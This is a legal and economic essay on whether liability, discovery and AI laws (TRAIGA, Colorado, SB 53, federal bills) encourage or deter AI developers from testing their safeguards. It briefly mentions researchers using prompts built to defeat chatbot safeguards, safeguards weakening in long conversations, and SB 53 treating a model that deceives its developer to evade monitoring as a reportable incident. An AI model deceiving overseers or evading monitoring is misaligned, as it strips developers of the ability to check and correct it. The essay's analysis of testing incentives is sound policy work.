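In US copyright cases, knowledge mainly affects the size of the award. An owner who registered a work in time can choose statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss. These range from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For 1,000 books, that is $750,000 to $30 million, or up to $150 million for willful infringement. In New York, an owner can prove willfulness by showing that the infringer knew it was infringing, recklessly disregarded the owner's rights or was willfully blind to them.

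As Judge Stein points out in *Opinion & Order* (2026), a court may also reduce the award to as little as $200 if the infringer proves its good faith. Developers can rarely rely on this reduction for published books, because it normally isn't available to someone who had access to copies with a copyright notice.

A test that finds memorized text doesn't by itself prove that the developer infringed willfully. The developer may know that its model can output the text and still believe that fair use allows this. But that belief would be harder to defend if the test showed that the chatbot gives complete song lyrics to anyone who asks, and the developer released it unchanged.

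Knowledge can be more damaging in injury cases. Many states allow punitive damages, which punish the defendant, on top of compensation. In California, the injured person needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. Richard Grimshaw, the plaintiff in *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), was 13 when a Ford Pinto caught fire after a collision and burned him severely. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and several possible fixes would have cost less than $10 a car. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the lower sum. Without the crash tests, Grimshaw could still have argued that the car was defective, but his case for punitive damages would have been much weaker.

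A dated test report can also help a plaintiff show when the developer should have started warning people. In the *Raine* case, an internal report from before Adam's death could show when OpenAI learned that its safeguards weaken in long conversations. OpenAI did not give that date in its blog post.

Plaintiffs can obtain such reports through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records if the request is proportionate. In the OpenAI cases, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to produce portions of its president's journal, as Bloomberg Law reported. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026), her order also found that a witness OpenAI had chosen to testify on its behalf was insufficiently prepared, and said that this had frustrated the questioning. A company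 must prepare such a witness with the information reasonably available to it, so it can't avoid a question by sending someone who doesn't know the answer.

Having a lawyer order the test doesn't reliably keep it secret either. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but not the facts discussed in them. A separate rule protects some material that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit, but it usually doesn't cover a safety test that the developer would have run anyway.

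### What limits the gain from not knowing

In a negligence case, the developer is liable for risks that a reasonable company would have discovered. A federal appeals court applied this idea in *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a dying insulation worker's suit against asbestos manufacturers. It held that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its product, keep up with research and test the product as thoroughly as its dangers warrant. The manufacturers couldn't escape liability by saying they had never studied how their products affected insulation workers.

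This "should have known" standard makes ignorance a poor defense against paying compensation. Ignorance is more likely to help a company avoid punitive damages, because carelessly failing to discover a danger isn't the same as consciously disregarding it.

The doctrine of willful blindness fills part of that gap. In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered a Hong Kong company, Pentalpha, that had copied all but the cosmetic features of a French competitor's deep fryer. The fryer it bought to copy was made for a foreign market, so it had no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. He didn't find the competitor's patent and wrote that Pentalpha's fryer infringed none of the patents he had found.

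Pentalpha was liable for inducing its customers to infringe only if it knew that their sales infringed a patent. The Court held by eight votes to one that willful blindness counted as knowledge. It has two requirements:

1. The defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant takes deliberate actions to avoid learning that fact.

The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that the Supreme Court had never before applied willful blindness, a criminal-law doctrine, in a civil patent case. The Court kept the doctrine narrow. A company is reckless if it knows of a substantial, unjustified risk and negligent if it should have known of one, but it is not willfully blind unless it also makes a deliberate effort to avoid learning the truth.

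If an engineer tells her manager that a chatbot probably gives suicide instructions in long conversations, and the manager cancels the test so that nobody can confirm it, that looks like willful blindness. A start-up that never thought about long conversations is at most negligent. Cases in between are harder, such as a manager who cancels the same test because the budget ran out. That manager has avoided learning something, but perhaps didn't cancel the test for that reason, and a plaintiff might need internal messages to prove the motive. A developer that hires outside testers but forbids them to try the attack it is worried about resembles Pentalpha, which kept its lawyer uninformed.

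Some laws require testing. The EU AI Act makes adversarial testing compulsory for the most capable general-purpose models, so their providers can be fined for not doing it. The EU's Product Liability Directive is less direct. It includes a presumption against a developer that withholds evidence, but that presumption doesn't apply to a developer that never ran the test. The injured person would then have to rely on something else, such as the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove.

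### Shavell's model

The economist Steven Shavell studied this problem in general terms. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, asked whether liability gives people who might cause harm a good reason to learn about the danger first. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarize the results and extend the model. A company spends x on care, and an accident happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. If the accident causes damage d, the expected total cost is

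x + p(x) × d

The company doesn't know in advance whether d is large or small. Without more information, it has to choose one level of care for the average danger. That level is too low if the product turns out to be dangerous and too high if the product is fairly safe. With the information, the company can choose the right level in each case. The information is worth buying if choosing the right level saves more than the information costs.

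Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm it causes, so it saves as much as society does by learning about the risk and has the right incentive to investigate. Under negligence, the incentive depends on how courts define the standard. Shavell compared rules under which only the level of care matters with rules under which a court also considers whether the company should have informed itself. Bajtelsmit and Thistle also describe a second 1992 article, in which Kaplow and Shavell argue that negligence can lead companies to investigate too much. A company that meets the standard of care pays nothing for the harm that still occurs, so the information is worth more to the company than to society.

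These results assume that a company pays only for the harm it causes. Punitive damages break that assumption, because two companies that cause the same $10 million injury may pay very different amounts depending on what is in their files.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer can test a chatbot for one serious flaw before release. The test costs $1 million. There is a 20% chance that the flaw exists, and if nobody fixes it, it causes damages of $10 million. Fixing it costs $1 million, and the developer can't fix a flaw it hasn't found.

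If the developer doesn't test, its expected cost is 0.2 × 10 = 2. If it tests and the fix works completely, the cost is 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2, so testing is cheaper.

Now suppose the fix only halves the harm, leaving damages of 5, and a court triples those damages because documents prove that the developer knew. Testing then costs

1 + 0.2 × (1 + 3 × 5) = 4.2

Not testing still costs 2, so it is cheaper than testing. If the court also triples damages for a flaw the developer failed to test for, not testing costs 0.2 × 30 = 6, and testing is cheaper again.

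| Situation | Not testing | Testing, if the test costs 1 | Testing, if the test costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fix works completely | 2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| The fix halves the harm, ordinary damages | 2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| The fix halves the harm, triple damages only for a known flaw | 2 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| The fix halves the harm, triple damages for known and untested flaws | 6 | 4.2 | 3.7 |

The row with ordinary damages shows that the penalty isn't always the reason a developer doesn't test. When the fix is only half effective and the test costs 1, testing costs slightly more than it saves even without triple damages, so the test isn't worthwhile for society either. Lawmakers should worry about the case where the same test costs 0.5. Society gains from that test because the total cost falls from 2 to 1.7, but triple damages for known flaws raise the developer's cost to 3.7, so it doesn't test.

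A developer also has to guess whether a court would punish it for not testing. If the chance of triple damages for an untested flaw is q, not testing costs 2 + 4q. If a test costs 1, testing is cheaper only if q is above 55 percent, and if a test costs 0.5, the threshold is 42.5 percent. Willful blindness is hard to prove, so a cynical developer might put the chance well below either figure.

The assumption about known flaws is harsh, however. A developer that found a flaw, removed half the danger and warned its users has a good argument that it didn't consciously disregard anyone's safety. If courts accept that argument and award only ordinary damages, testing costs 2.2 at most. If damages triple, a developer that finds the flaw and does nothing faces the highest cost, 1 + 0.2 × 30 = 7. The incentive to test therefore depends heavily on whether juries distinguish an imperfect repair from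 no repair.

Under a negligence rule, if a court doesn't find the failure to test unreasonable, a developer that doesn't test pays nothing, and testing can only add to its costs. If a court finds that reasonable care requires the test and the half-effective fix, and nothing more, testing costs the developer $1.2 million and not testing costs it $2 million. The developer will then run the $1 million test even though it costs society more than it saves. This is the excessive testing that Kaplow and Shavell describe.

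### What insurance changes

The example also leaves out insurance. Suppose an insurer charges the untested developer a premium of 2, the average expected loss. After a bad test result and a half-effective fix, the premium would be 5. Testing is therefore a gamble that the developer could avoid by staying uninformed and paying 2. Economists call this classification risk. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that it can give information zero or negative value to a cautious company, under strict liability as well as negligence, even if the information is free.

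Their result depends on what the insurer can see. In earlier work, they found that information keeps its value to the company if the insurer can't tell which customers have investigated their risks. They also note that insurers often adjust premiums at renewal, so a company that causes many accidents still pays more eventually. An insurer of AI developers could also require a test before selling a policy, which would stop a developer from getting cheap cover by staying ignorant of its risks.

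### What OpenAI had to hand over

The dispute over ChatGPT's logs shows how much an AI developer may have to disclose. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversations in the ordinary course of business. In July 2025, the plaintiffs asked for 120 million of them. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, and the plaintiffs accepted. In October, OpenAI tried to hand over only the conversations in that sample that its own search would find, but Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026.

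Stein agreed with Wang that even conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' works could be relevant, partly because they might support OpenAI's fair use defense. A developer that defends itself by citing a low failure rate should have to let the other side check the conversations in which nothing went wrong, because they make up most of the total used to calculate that rate.

The orders don't show that keeping records was a mistake. OpenAI's best evidence on regurgitation, the count of 24 in 20 million conversations, came from the logs it had tried to withhold. Deleting the logs might have been worse. In July, The New York Times (2026) and other news organizations moved for sanctions, partly over OpenAI's alleged failure to preserve logs. If the court grants the motion, OpenAI could lose the right to rely on that count. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it generally has to preserve relevant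 evidence, so destroying test results at that stage to avoid knowledge is dangerous.

### Can a developer keep its lawyers' advice secret?

A second dispute concerns legal advice. An OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis in 2018, and the company used them to make two datasets, Books1 and Books2, for training GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022. In March 2024, its lawyers told the authors suing it that the deletion was "due to their non-use". When the authors asked for all the reasons for the deletion, OpenAI said those reasons were privileged, and it later tried to withdraw its earlier explanation.

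*Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI’s Objection* (2025), filed by authors suing OpenAI, argues that the company destroyed evidence of piracy by deleting training datasets. The plaintiffs say that these are the only training datasets OpenAI has ever deleted, and that they were still in use at the time. OpenAI (2025) replies that it had already stopped training with them, that the first lawsuit over its training on books came a year later, and that the deletion has nothing to do with whether the training infringed copyright. OpenAI has since recovered copies and given them to the plaintiffs, who say the copies are incomplete.

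On November 24, 2025, Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived the privilege because it had disclosed one of its reasons for the deletion, kept changing its position, and put its good faith at issue by denying willful infringement. She ordered the company to hand over its 2022 communications with in-house lawyers about the deletion and to let the authors question those lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reported that the messages could expose OpenAI to billions of dollars in damages if they show that it knowingly broke the law.

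Her third reason had the widest implications. Nearly every developer accused of willful infringement will deny it. If a denial were enough to waive privilege, a developer that found a serious leak would have a reason not to ask its lawyers about it.

Stein set the whole order aside on February 6, 2026. He held that "non-use" disclosed no legal advice and that OpenAI had consistently claimed privilege over communications with its lawyers, although he called one of its explanations "inartful". He also distinguished denying willfulness, which the authors must prove, from claiming to have acted in good faith. OpenAI had promised not to claim good faith. It may still use facts to dispute willfulness, but if its employees testify that they thought their conduct was lawful, it may have to disclose the legal advice behind that belief. The law firm Sterne Kessler calls the decision a roadmap for defendants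 who want to contest willfulness without giving up privilege.

The ruling is about deleted datasets, so applying it to safeguard tests is an inference. It probably means a developer can ask a lawyer what a bad test result implies without disclosing the answer, but the test result itself remains open to discovery. A careful developer whose best defense is that lawyers reviewed the tests and considered the product lawful must also choose between telling the jury so and keeping the lawyers' advice secret.

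Some commentators think companies face legal risk whether they keep pirated data or delete it. *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v OpenAI again holding waived attorney client privilege* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) contrasts Wang's view that deleting pirated books could be evidence of willfulness with the ruling in Bartz, where Judge Alsup faulted Anthropic for keeping its pirated books. The conflict is real for pirated data, since the developer shouldn't have had the data in the first place. It is less of a problem for test results, which a developer can keep without infringing copyright.

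### What Rule 407 protects

A developer that repairs a safeguard after someone gets hurt may worry that a jury will treat the repair as an admission of fault. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if a later measure would have made the injury less likely, the injured person can't use it to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. She can use it for other purposes, such as proving that a better safeguard was feasible if the developer denies it.

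Whether someone can offer a new safeguard as proof of a defect depends on whether the developer added it before or after the injury. If a developer adds a self-harm filter on March 10, someone injured on March 1 can't use the filter as proof, but someone injured on April 1 while using an app that still ran the old version can, because by then the developer had the better filter and hadn't put it everywhere.

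Rule 407 generally doesn't protect the test that led to the repair. After the crash in *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986), the manufacturer studied the stress on a part. A federal appeals court held that the study was not a remedial measure, because a company has to find a fault before it can remedy it. Some courts have given internal investigations more protection. Under the general approach, a judge might exclude evidence of the new filter but let the jury read the report showing that the old one failed 12 percent of the time. The rule therefore encourages developers to repair known flaws but gives them little reassurance about looking for unknown ones.

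The rule also applies to federal courts, while most of the suits by ChatGPT users' families are in California state courts. California has a similar rule, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) its supreme court held that the rule doesn't apply to strict product liability. The court reasoned that a mass producer wouldn't leave a defect in place, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of a repair from one jury. That argument is good for known flaws in a product like ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users, but it is weaker for tests, because a developer that doesn't test can't know how many lawsuits it is risking.

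### How companies have behaved

None of this proves that liability makes AI companies test less or more. The OpenAI disputes are about logs and deleted books, and they don't show whether the company changed its testing as a result. The *Raine* case is a little more relevant because the family uses OpenAI's own published test score and blog post against it. A cautious lawyer might advise the next developer to publish less, but that developer could still test as much, or could respond to the lawsuit by testing long conversations more thoroughly.

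Direct evidence would have to come from inside the companies. A researcher could compare testing plans and budgets from before and after a ruling such as *Garcia*, or check whether lawyers had narrowed or canceled particular tests. It would still be hard to separate the effect of liability from other influences, including the AI Act, customers' demands and the companies' own worries about safety. Without such a comparison, it is plausible but unproven that liability discourages testing, or that it encourages it.

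Social media companies have faced this problem for longer. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research, including a finding that 32 percent of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. The research became important to people suing Meta. In 2025, current and former employees told Congress that the company had responded by restricting research on sensitive subjects and involving lawyers more closely. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since 2022.

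In court filings, the school districts suing social media companies make a similar allegation about an earlier study. In 2020, Meta and the research company Nielsen asked people to stop using Facebook for a week. According to the plaintiffs, those who stopped felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and Meta ended the project after seeing the results. Meta says it ended the project because the method was flawed. In October 2025, a trial judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that under the crime-fraud exception, privilege didn't protect some of the advice Meta's lawyers had given its researchers. Wang and Stein later declined to apply that exception to OpenAI's messages about the deletion.

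This record supports the worry that companies may study a danger less once their research has hurt them. It doesn't show that liability was the cause, because Haugen's leak also severely damaged Meta's reputation, and several of the claims come from people in conflict with the company. Ignorance didn't fully protect companies either, since a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026. Outsiders can't easily measure how Instagram affects teenagers without the company's data, but they can test a chatbot's safeguards by sending it prompts, as Ahmed and colleagues did. They may therefore find and publish flaws that an AI developer refused to test for.

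### How *Cox* changes the incentive in copyright

Before *Cox*, a developer risked contributory liability if it discovered that its users were getting protected text and kept the service running unchanged. This encouraged developers to fix the leaks they knew about but discouraged them from looking for more. Now that knowledge without intent isn't enough, a test that finds leaks creates less legal risk. Willful blindness also matters less for these claims, since it mainly substitutes for knowledge.

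But the change doesn't give developers a reason to test. If a developer expects to pay nothing for its users' infringement whether or not it investigates, a $1 million test saves it nothing. *Cox* has therefore removed much of the reward for both ignorance and testing on contributory claims.

Other copyright rules still give developers some reason to investigate. If a court decides that the developer itself made the infringing copy, *Cox* doesn't protect it, and willfulness can raise the damages. A developer that pleads fair use also has the burden of proof, so it needs evidence that its model rarely reproduces protected works.

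But a developer can wait until someone sues to collect that evidence. In US federal courts, a party can usually keep an expert's work secret if that expert won't testify. A developer could have one expert run many tests privately, then hire another to present the kind of test that went well. The other side can run its own tests, but by then the developer may have sold the product for years without knowing, or trying to find out, how much protected text it was outputting.

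## Which laws protect those who look for failures?

Lawmakers can make testing less risky by protecting a company that finds its own violation. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 does this. Colorado included a stricter version in its 2024 AI law, but has since replaced that law with one without the protection. Both defenses cover only penalties that the state seeks, so neither would help a developer sued by a family like the Raines.

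### Texas: finding without fixing

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (TRAIGA) bans a short list of practices, such as developing an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide. Only the state attorney general can sue. Penalties run from $10,000 for a violation the company could have cured to $200,000 for one it couldn't, plus up to $40,000 for each day a violation continues.

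A company is not liable if it discovers the violation through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing", through feedback from other people, or by following a state agency's guidelines. It is also not liable if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework.

Law firms disagree about how to read the part about NIST. DLA Piper (2025) treats compliance with the framework as a separate safe harbor, while Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* seems to make it a condition of the defense for self-discovery. The act's wording fits a narrower reading, in which the framework matters only for internal reviews. Under that reading, a company that finds a violation by red teaming doesn't need to follow NIST, and a company that follows NIST but finds no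 violation has no defense.

Oddly, the testing defense doesn't require a company to cure the violation it finds. A separate section already protects companies that do. The attorney general must give 60 days' written notice, and can't sue if the company cures the violation in that time, documents the cure and changes its policies to prevent a repeat. So the testing defense matters mainly to a company that found a violation and did not fix it in time. Read literally, it would protect a company that read the test report and did nothing. A court could avoid that result by treating the company's conduct after the discovery as a new violation, and the daily penalty for continuing violations gives this reading some support.

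Most of TRAIGA's bans depend on intent, so an ordinary safeguard failure usually doesn't violate the law, and the defense may rarely come up. A red team can discover that a chatbot encourages suicide, but it can't tell from the chatbot's answers whether the developer intended this. The defense would be more useful to a large company whose safety team discovers that another team has deliberately built something TRAIGA bans.

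TRAIGA also helps testers by not letting the attorney general seek penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. But it doesn't keep test results secret. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can demand the company's performance metrics and a list of known limitations. TRAIGA also has a "sandbox" program for trying out systems under lighter regulation, though Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* points out that the core bans still apply to participants.

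### Colorado: a better defense that is gone

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) addressed discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring and lending. It gave a defense to a company that "discovers and cures" a violation through adversarial testing, user feedback or internal review. The company also had to follow either both NIST's risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, or an equivalent framework. The company had the burden of proving that it met these conditions.

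The same law required a developer to report discrimination risks to the attorney general and its known customers within 90 days of discovering that its system had probably caused discrimination, according to the legislature's summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A test could therefore create a duty to report, but a company that reported the problem and fixed it had a defense. This rule was better for the public than Texas's, because a company got no defense for finding a problem and leaving it unfixed.

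Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect, so nobody will learn how well it would have worked. Elon Musk's xAI challenged the law on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. On April 27, 2026, two months before the law was due to start, a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing it, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. The governor signed the replacement on May 14. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

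The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, is mostly about telling people when software influences an important decision about them. It has no defense for discovering one's own violations. The attorney general must offer 60 days to cure a violation if a cure seems possible, but can skip this for a knowing or repeated violation. The cure provision expires in 2030. Complying with the bill is not a defense under any other law, including product liability law.

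Suppose a developer tests its loan-scoring software and finds that it underrates applicants who have recently changed jobs. The new law requires the developer to tell the lenders about "known limitations". If it doesn't, it knowingly violates the law and may lose the 60 days. A developer that never ran the test has no such limitation to report. This gives developers some reason not to test, although their customers can ask for test results and Colorado's discrimination laws still apply. General chatbots mostly fall outside the law if their developers don't market them for such decisions and their terms forbid that use.

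### Reporting duties in California and New York

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws passed by California, New York and Illinois that regulate the most powerful models through transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports. These laws require companies to tell the public or the state what they know, but they don't excuse a violation because the company found it.

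Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, and to summarize the results when they release a new model. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under New York's RAISE Act, which starts in January 2027, they will have 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million in California and $3 million for a repeat violation in New York.

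Under SB 53, it can count as a critical safety incident when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but not when this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke that behavior. Without this exclusion, a red team that did its job well could routinely produce reportable incidents, and its managers might prefer easier tests. SB 53 also forbids retaliation against employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger to the authorities, which matters when someone else at the company wants to hide the failure they found.

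Disclosure duties have the same weakness as Colorado's new law, because a company can only report what it knows. California's SB 53 partly deals with this by making companies describe their testing in public, so anyone can read a framework with weak tests, even if it is legal. California also exempts incident reports from its public-records law, so a plaintiff's lawyer can't request them from the state, but she can seek the same facts from the company once she has sued.

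### The federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals for frontier AI that members of Congress were considering in early December 2026, none of them law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ over who does the testing.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would rely on independent verification organizations, which are private testers that developers don't control. Under MONITOR, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally.

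Under the July version of FRONTIER, a verification organization would judge whether a very large developer's framework was adequate for reducing catastrophic risk, while an auditor would certify only that a company followed its own framework, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Verification is much harder and more valuable, since an auditor could truthfully certify a company that follows a bad plan. That version also allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), and let developers redact their public reports to protect trade secrets or "risk-prevention mechanisms". Developers could use this exception to withhold many facts about a weak filter. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow.

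An earlier draft from June, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have shielded the verification organizations themselves from liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. There is a decent case for this, since a tester that could be sued over every danger it missed might refuse the work or charge very high fees. But a tester with complete immunity loses little by being careless, and it has a reason to be lenient if the developer also chooses and pays it.

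The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If courts applied this rule regardless of fault, a developer would pay for such harm whether or not it had looked for the flaw. Shavell found that this kind of liability creates the right incentive to investigate. However, most of the draft's measures wouldn't start for 18 months.

Without waiting for Congress, the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. President Trump announced the AI task force in October. It isn't clear what the auditors will measure. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised the same objection in June to OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, noting that the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on methods that don't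 exist yet.

### When the test itself is a crime

Some safeguards exist to stop content that is illegal to make. The obvious way to test whether an image generator can produce child sexual abuse material is to prompt it to do so. If the safeguard fails, the tester has created the material, and producing or possessing it is a serious federal crime in the US. Federal law has no exception for safety testing. A prosecutor might well decide not to charge an honest tester, but few companies would want to rely on that.

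Developers can test indirectly, for example by checking whether the model makes both sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children, and assuming that a model able to do both could combine them. This gives some evidence of the model's abilities but little evidence of whether the filter would catch the combination, which a regulator needs to know. The problem has become more urgent in the EU since December 2, because the AI Act now calls for safeguards that demonstrably work against such material.

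In November 2025, the UK government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers designate AI developers and child-protection organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, as authorized testers. They could then legally check models for child abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government said it would bring in experts to design rules for keeping the material secure and protecting testers' wellbeing.

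Designation is a sensible condition here, because a general exemption for "research" would give an excuse to anybody the police caught with these images. But ministers decide who is on the list of approved organizations, and an independent researcher who isn't on it gets no protection, however good the work. An authorized tester might also find that a model fails badly but have no power to make the developer fix it.

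### Outside researchers

Researchers who test for ordinary failures don't face prison for looking at the results, but their testing may breach an AI company's terms of service. The team that extracted text of *Harry Potter* from four commercial models, for example, sent thousands of prompts designed to defeat safeguards, which these terms commonly forbid. A company can close the researchers' accounts, which may end the study, or sue them for breach of contract.

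Breaking a company's terms of service probably isn't hacking under US law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a license plate for money hadn't violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. A researcher with a paid account is in a similar position. A researcher who opens a new account after being banned is less safe, because the Court left open whether contract terms alone can put a computer off limits. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy against charging people for good-faith security research, but the policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it's unclear how far "security" covers testing for racial bias or copied novels.

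Copyright law may also be a problem for researchers. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act forbids people to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, even if they don't infringe the copyright. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption to test AI systems for bias and other harms. The Copyright Office took the concern seriously but recommended against the exemption, mainly because the obstacles the researchers described came from companies' terms and account bans, which it wouldn't remove.

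A measure counts under Section 1201 only if it controls access with the copyright owner's authority, and J. K. Rowling's publisher didn't authorize OpenAI's refusals. A claim against the *Harry Potter* team would therefore be weak. But a lawyer would establish that only after the university had received a threatening letter, and a graduate student may drop the project at that point.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. Companies would also promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts for the testing, with an independent party deciding who qualifies. The second promise matters more in practice because account bans are easy to impose and lawsuits are rare.

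The main argument against such a safe harbor is that a criminal looking for nerve agent instructions would also claim to be a researcher. Requiring researchers to register before they start, report dangerous results privately and give the company time to respond could address most of this problem. Ahmed and colleagues already did the last two when they told the companies about their results and waited 90 days. A statute would be more dependable than a voluntary promise, which the company could withdraw, perhaps just after an embarrassing paper.

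### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently given some outside evaluators far more access than any researcher with an ordinary account gets. Contracts protect these evaluators, so the extent of their protection depends on the terms.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

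The lack of a veto is the most valuable of these terms. A company that can block reports can let the public see only the good ones. Redaction is a smaller power but can still hide important findings. If an evaluator found that a filter failed in 12 percent of attacks, and the company redacted the figure as confidential, readers might learn only that the filter "could be improved". A useful rule would let a company hide how an attack works but never how often it succeeds. The agreed scope also matters, because an evaluator can't report on a system it wasn't allowed to examine.

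These agreements also don't bind courts, so a person who sues the developer could try to get the unredacted report from either party to the agreement. A developer that worries about this might narrow the scope of the next evaluation, just as it might narrow its own tests.

### What happened with environmental audits

AI testing laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, but environmental law has a longer record. Factories in the 1990s faced much the same choice about whether to look for failures, because inspecting themselves for illegal pollution created evidence against them.

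Legislators and regulators tried two remedies. Starting with Oregon in 1993, more than 20 states passed laws that kept a company's own audits out of evidence (audit privilege), waived penalties for violations it disclosed (immunity), or did both. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed privilege because it hides facts, and offered lower penalties instead. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds a violation through a regular audit can avoid the punitive part of the fine. The company must disclose the violation within 21 days, normally fix it within 60, and take steps to prevent another. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify. The EPA can still collect any money the company saved by breaking the law.

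The best evidence for protection comes from two studies by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel. *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the EPA's policy if state law gave them immunity or if regulators had recently targeted them for enforcement. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later complied better and polluted less.

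Other results are less encouraging. A 1998 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found little sign that the state laws had made companies audit more. Mary Evans, Lirong Liu and Sarah Stafford (2011) studied factories in Michigan and found little evidence that audits improved compliance with hazardous waste rules in the long run. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) found that the violations companies disclosed to the EPA were minor compared with those the agency found itself. Many of the disclosed violations concerned missing reports and records.

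Immunity probably increases disclosure, but there is little evidence that it increases honest testing. Researchers can count disclosures but not the audits that companies decided not to run. The companies that disclose may also be the ones that were already trying hardest, which would make immunity look more effective than it is.

The most useful finding for AI is that companies came forward when they had reason to think an inspector might come to them first. Texas has no inspectors who routinely test chatbots, so the companies its defense would protect face little risk of getting caught. The EU's AI Office could come closer to the EPA's position if it learns to test models itself. Even so, AI safeguards mostly lack the kind of numerical limit that pollution permits often set, which makes it clear whether a factory has complied.

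### Does a safe harbor reward paperwork?

Critics of safe harbors worry that companies will spend as little as they can to earn the protection. A company might run an easy red-team exercise each year, fix a few trivial problems, and use the records as a defense when someone gets hurt. The small violations that Pfaff and Sanchirico found in the EPA's files fit this worry well. Frameworks like NIST's increase the risk because a company can follow one carefully and still have a bad filter.

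Stricter conditions can answer much of this objection. Colorado's 2024 law required a fix, and the EPA requires a fix, prompt disclosure and steps to prevent a repeat. Disclosure alone is a weaker condition. VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) reports that Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a 2025 proposal, would have given AI developers a conditional shield from lawsuits if they published information about their models' training and specifications. Publishing this information helps customers choose, but it doesn't help a person hurt by a properly documented flaw.

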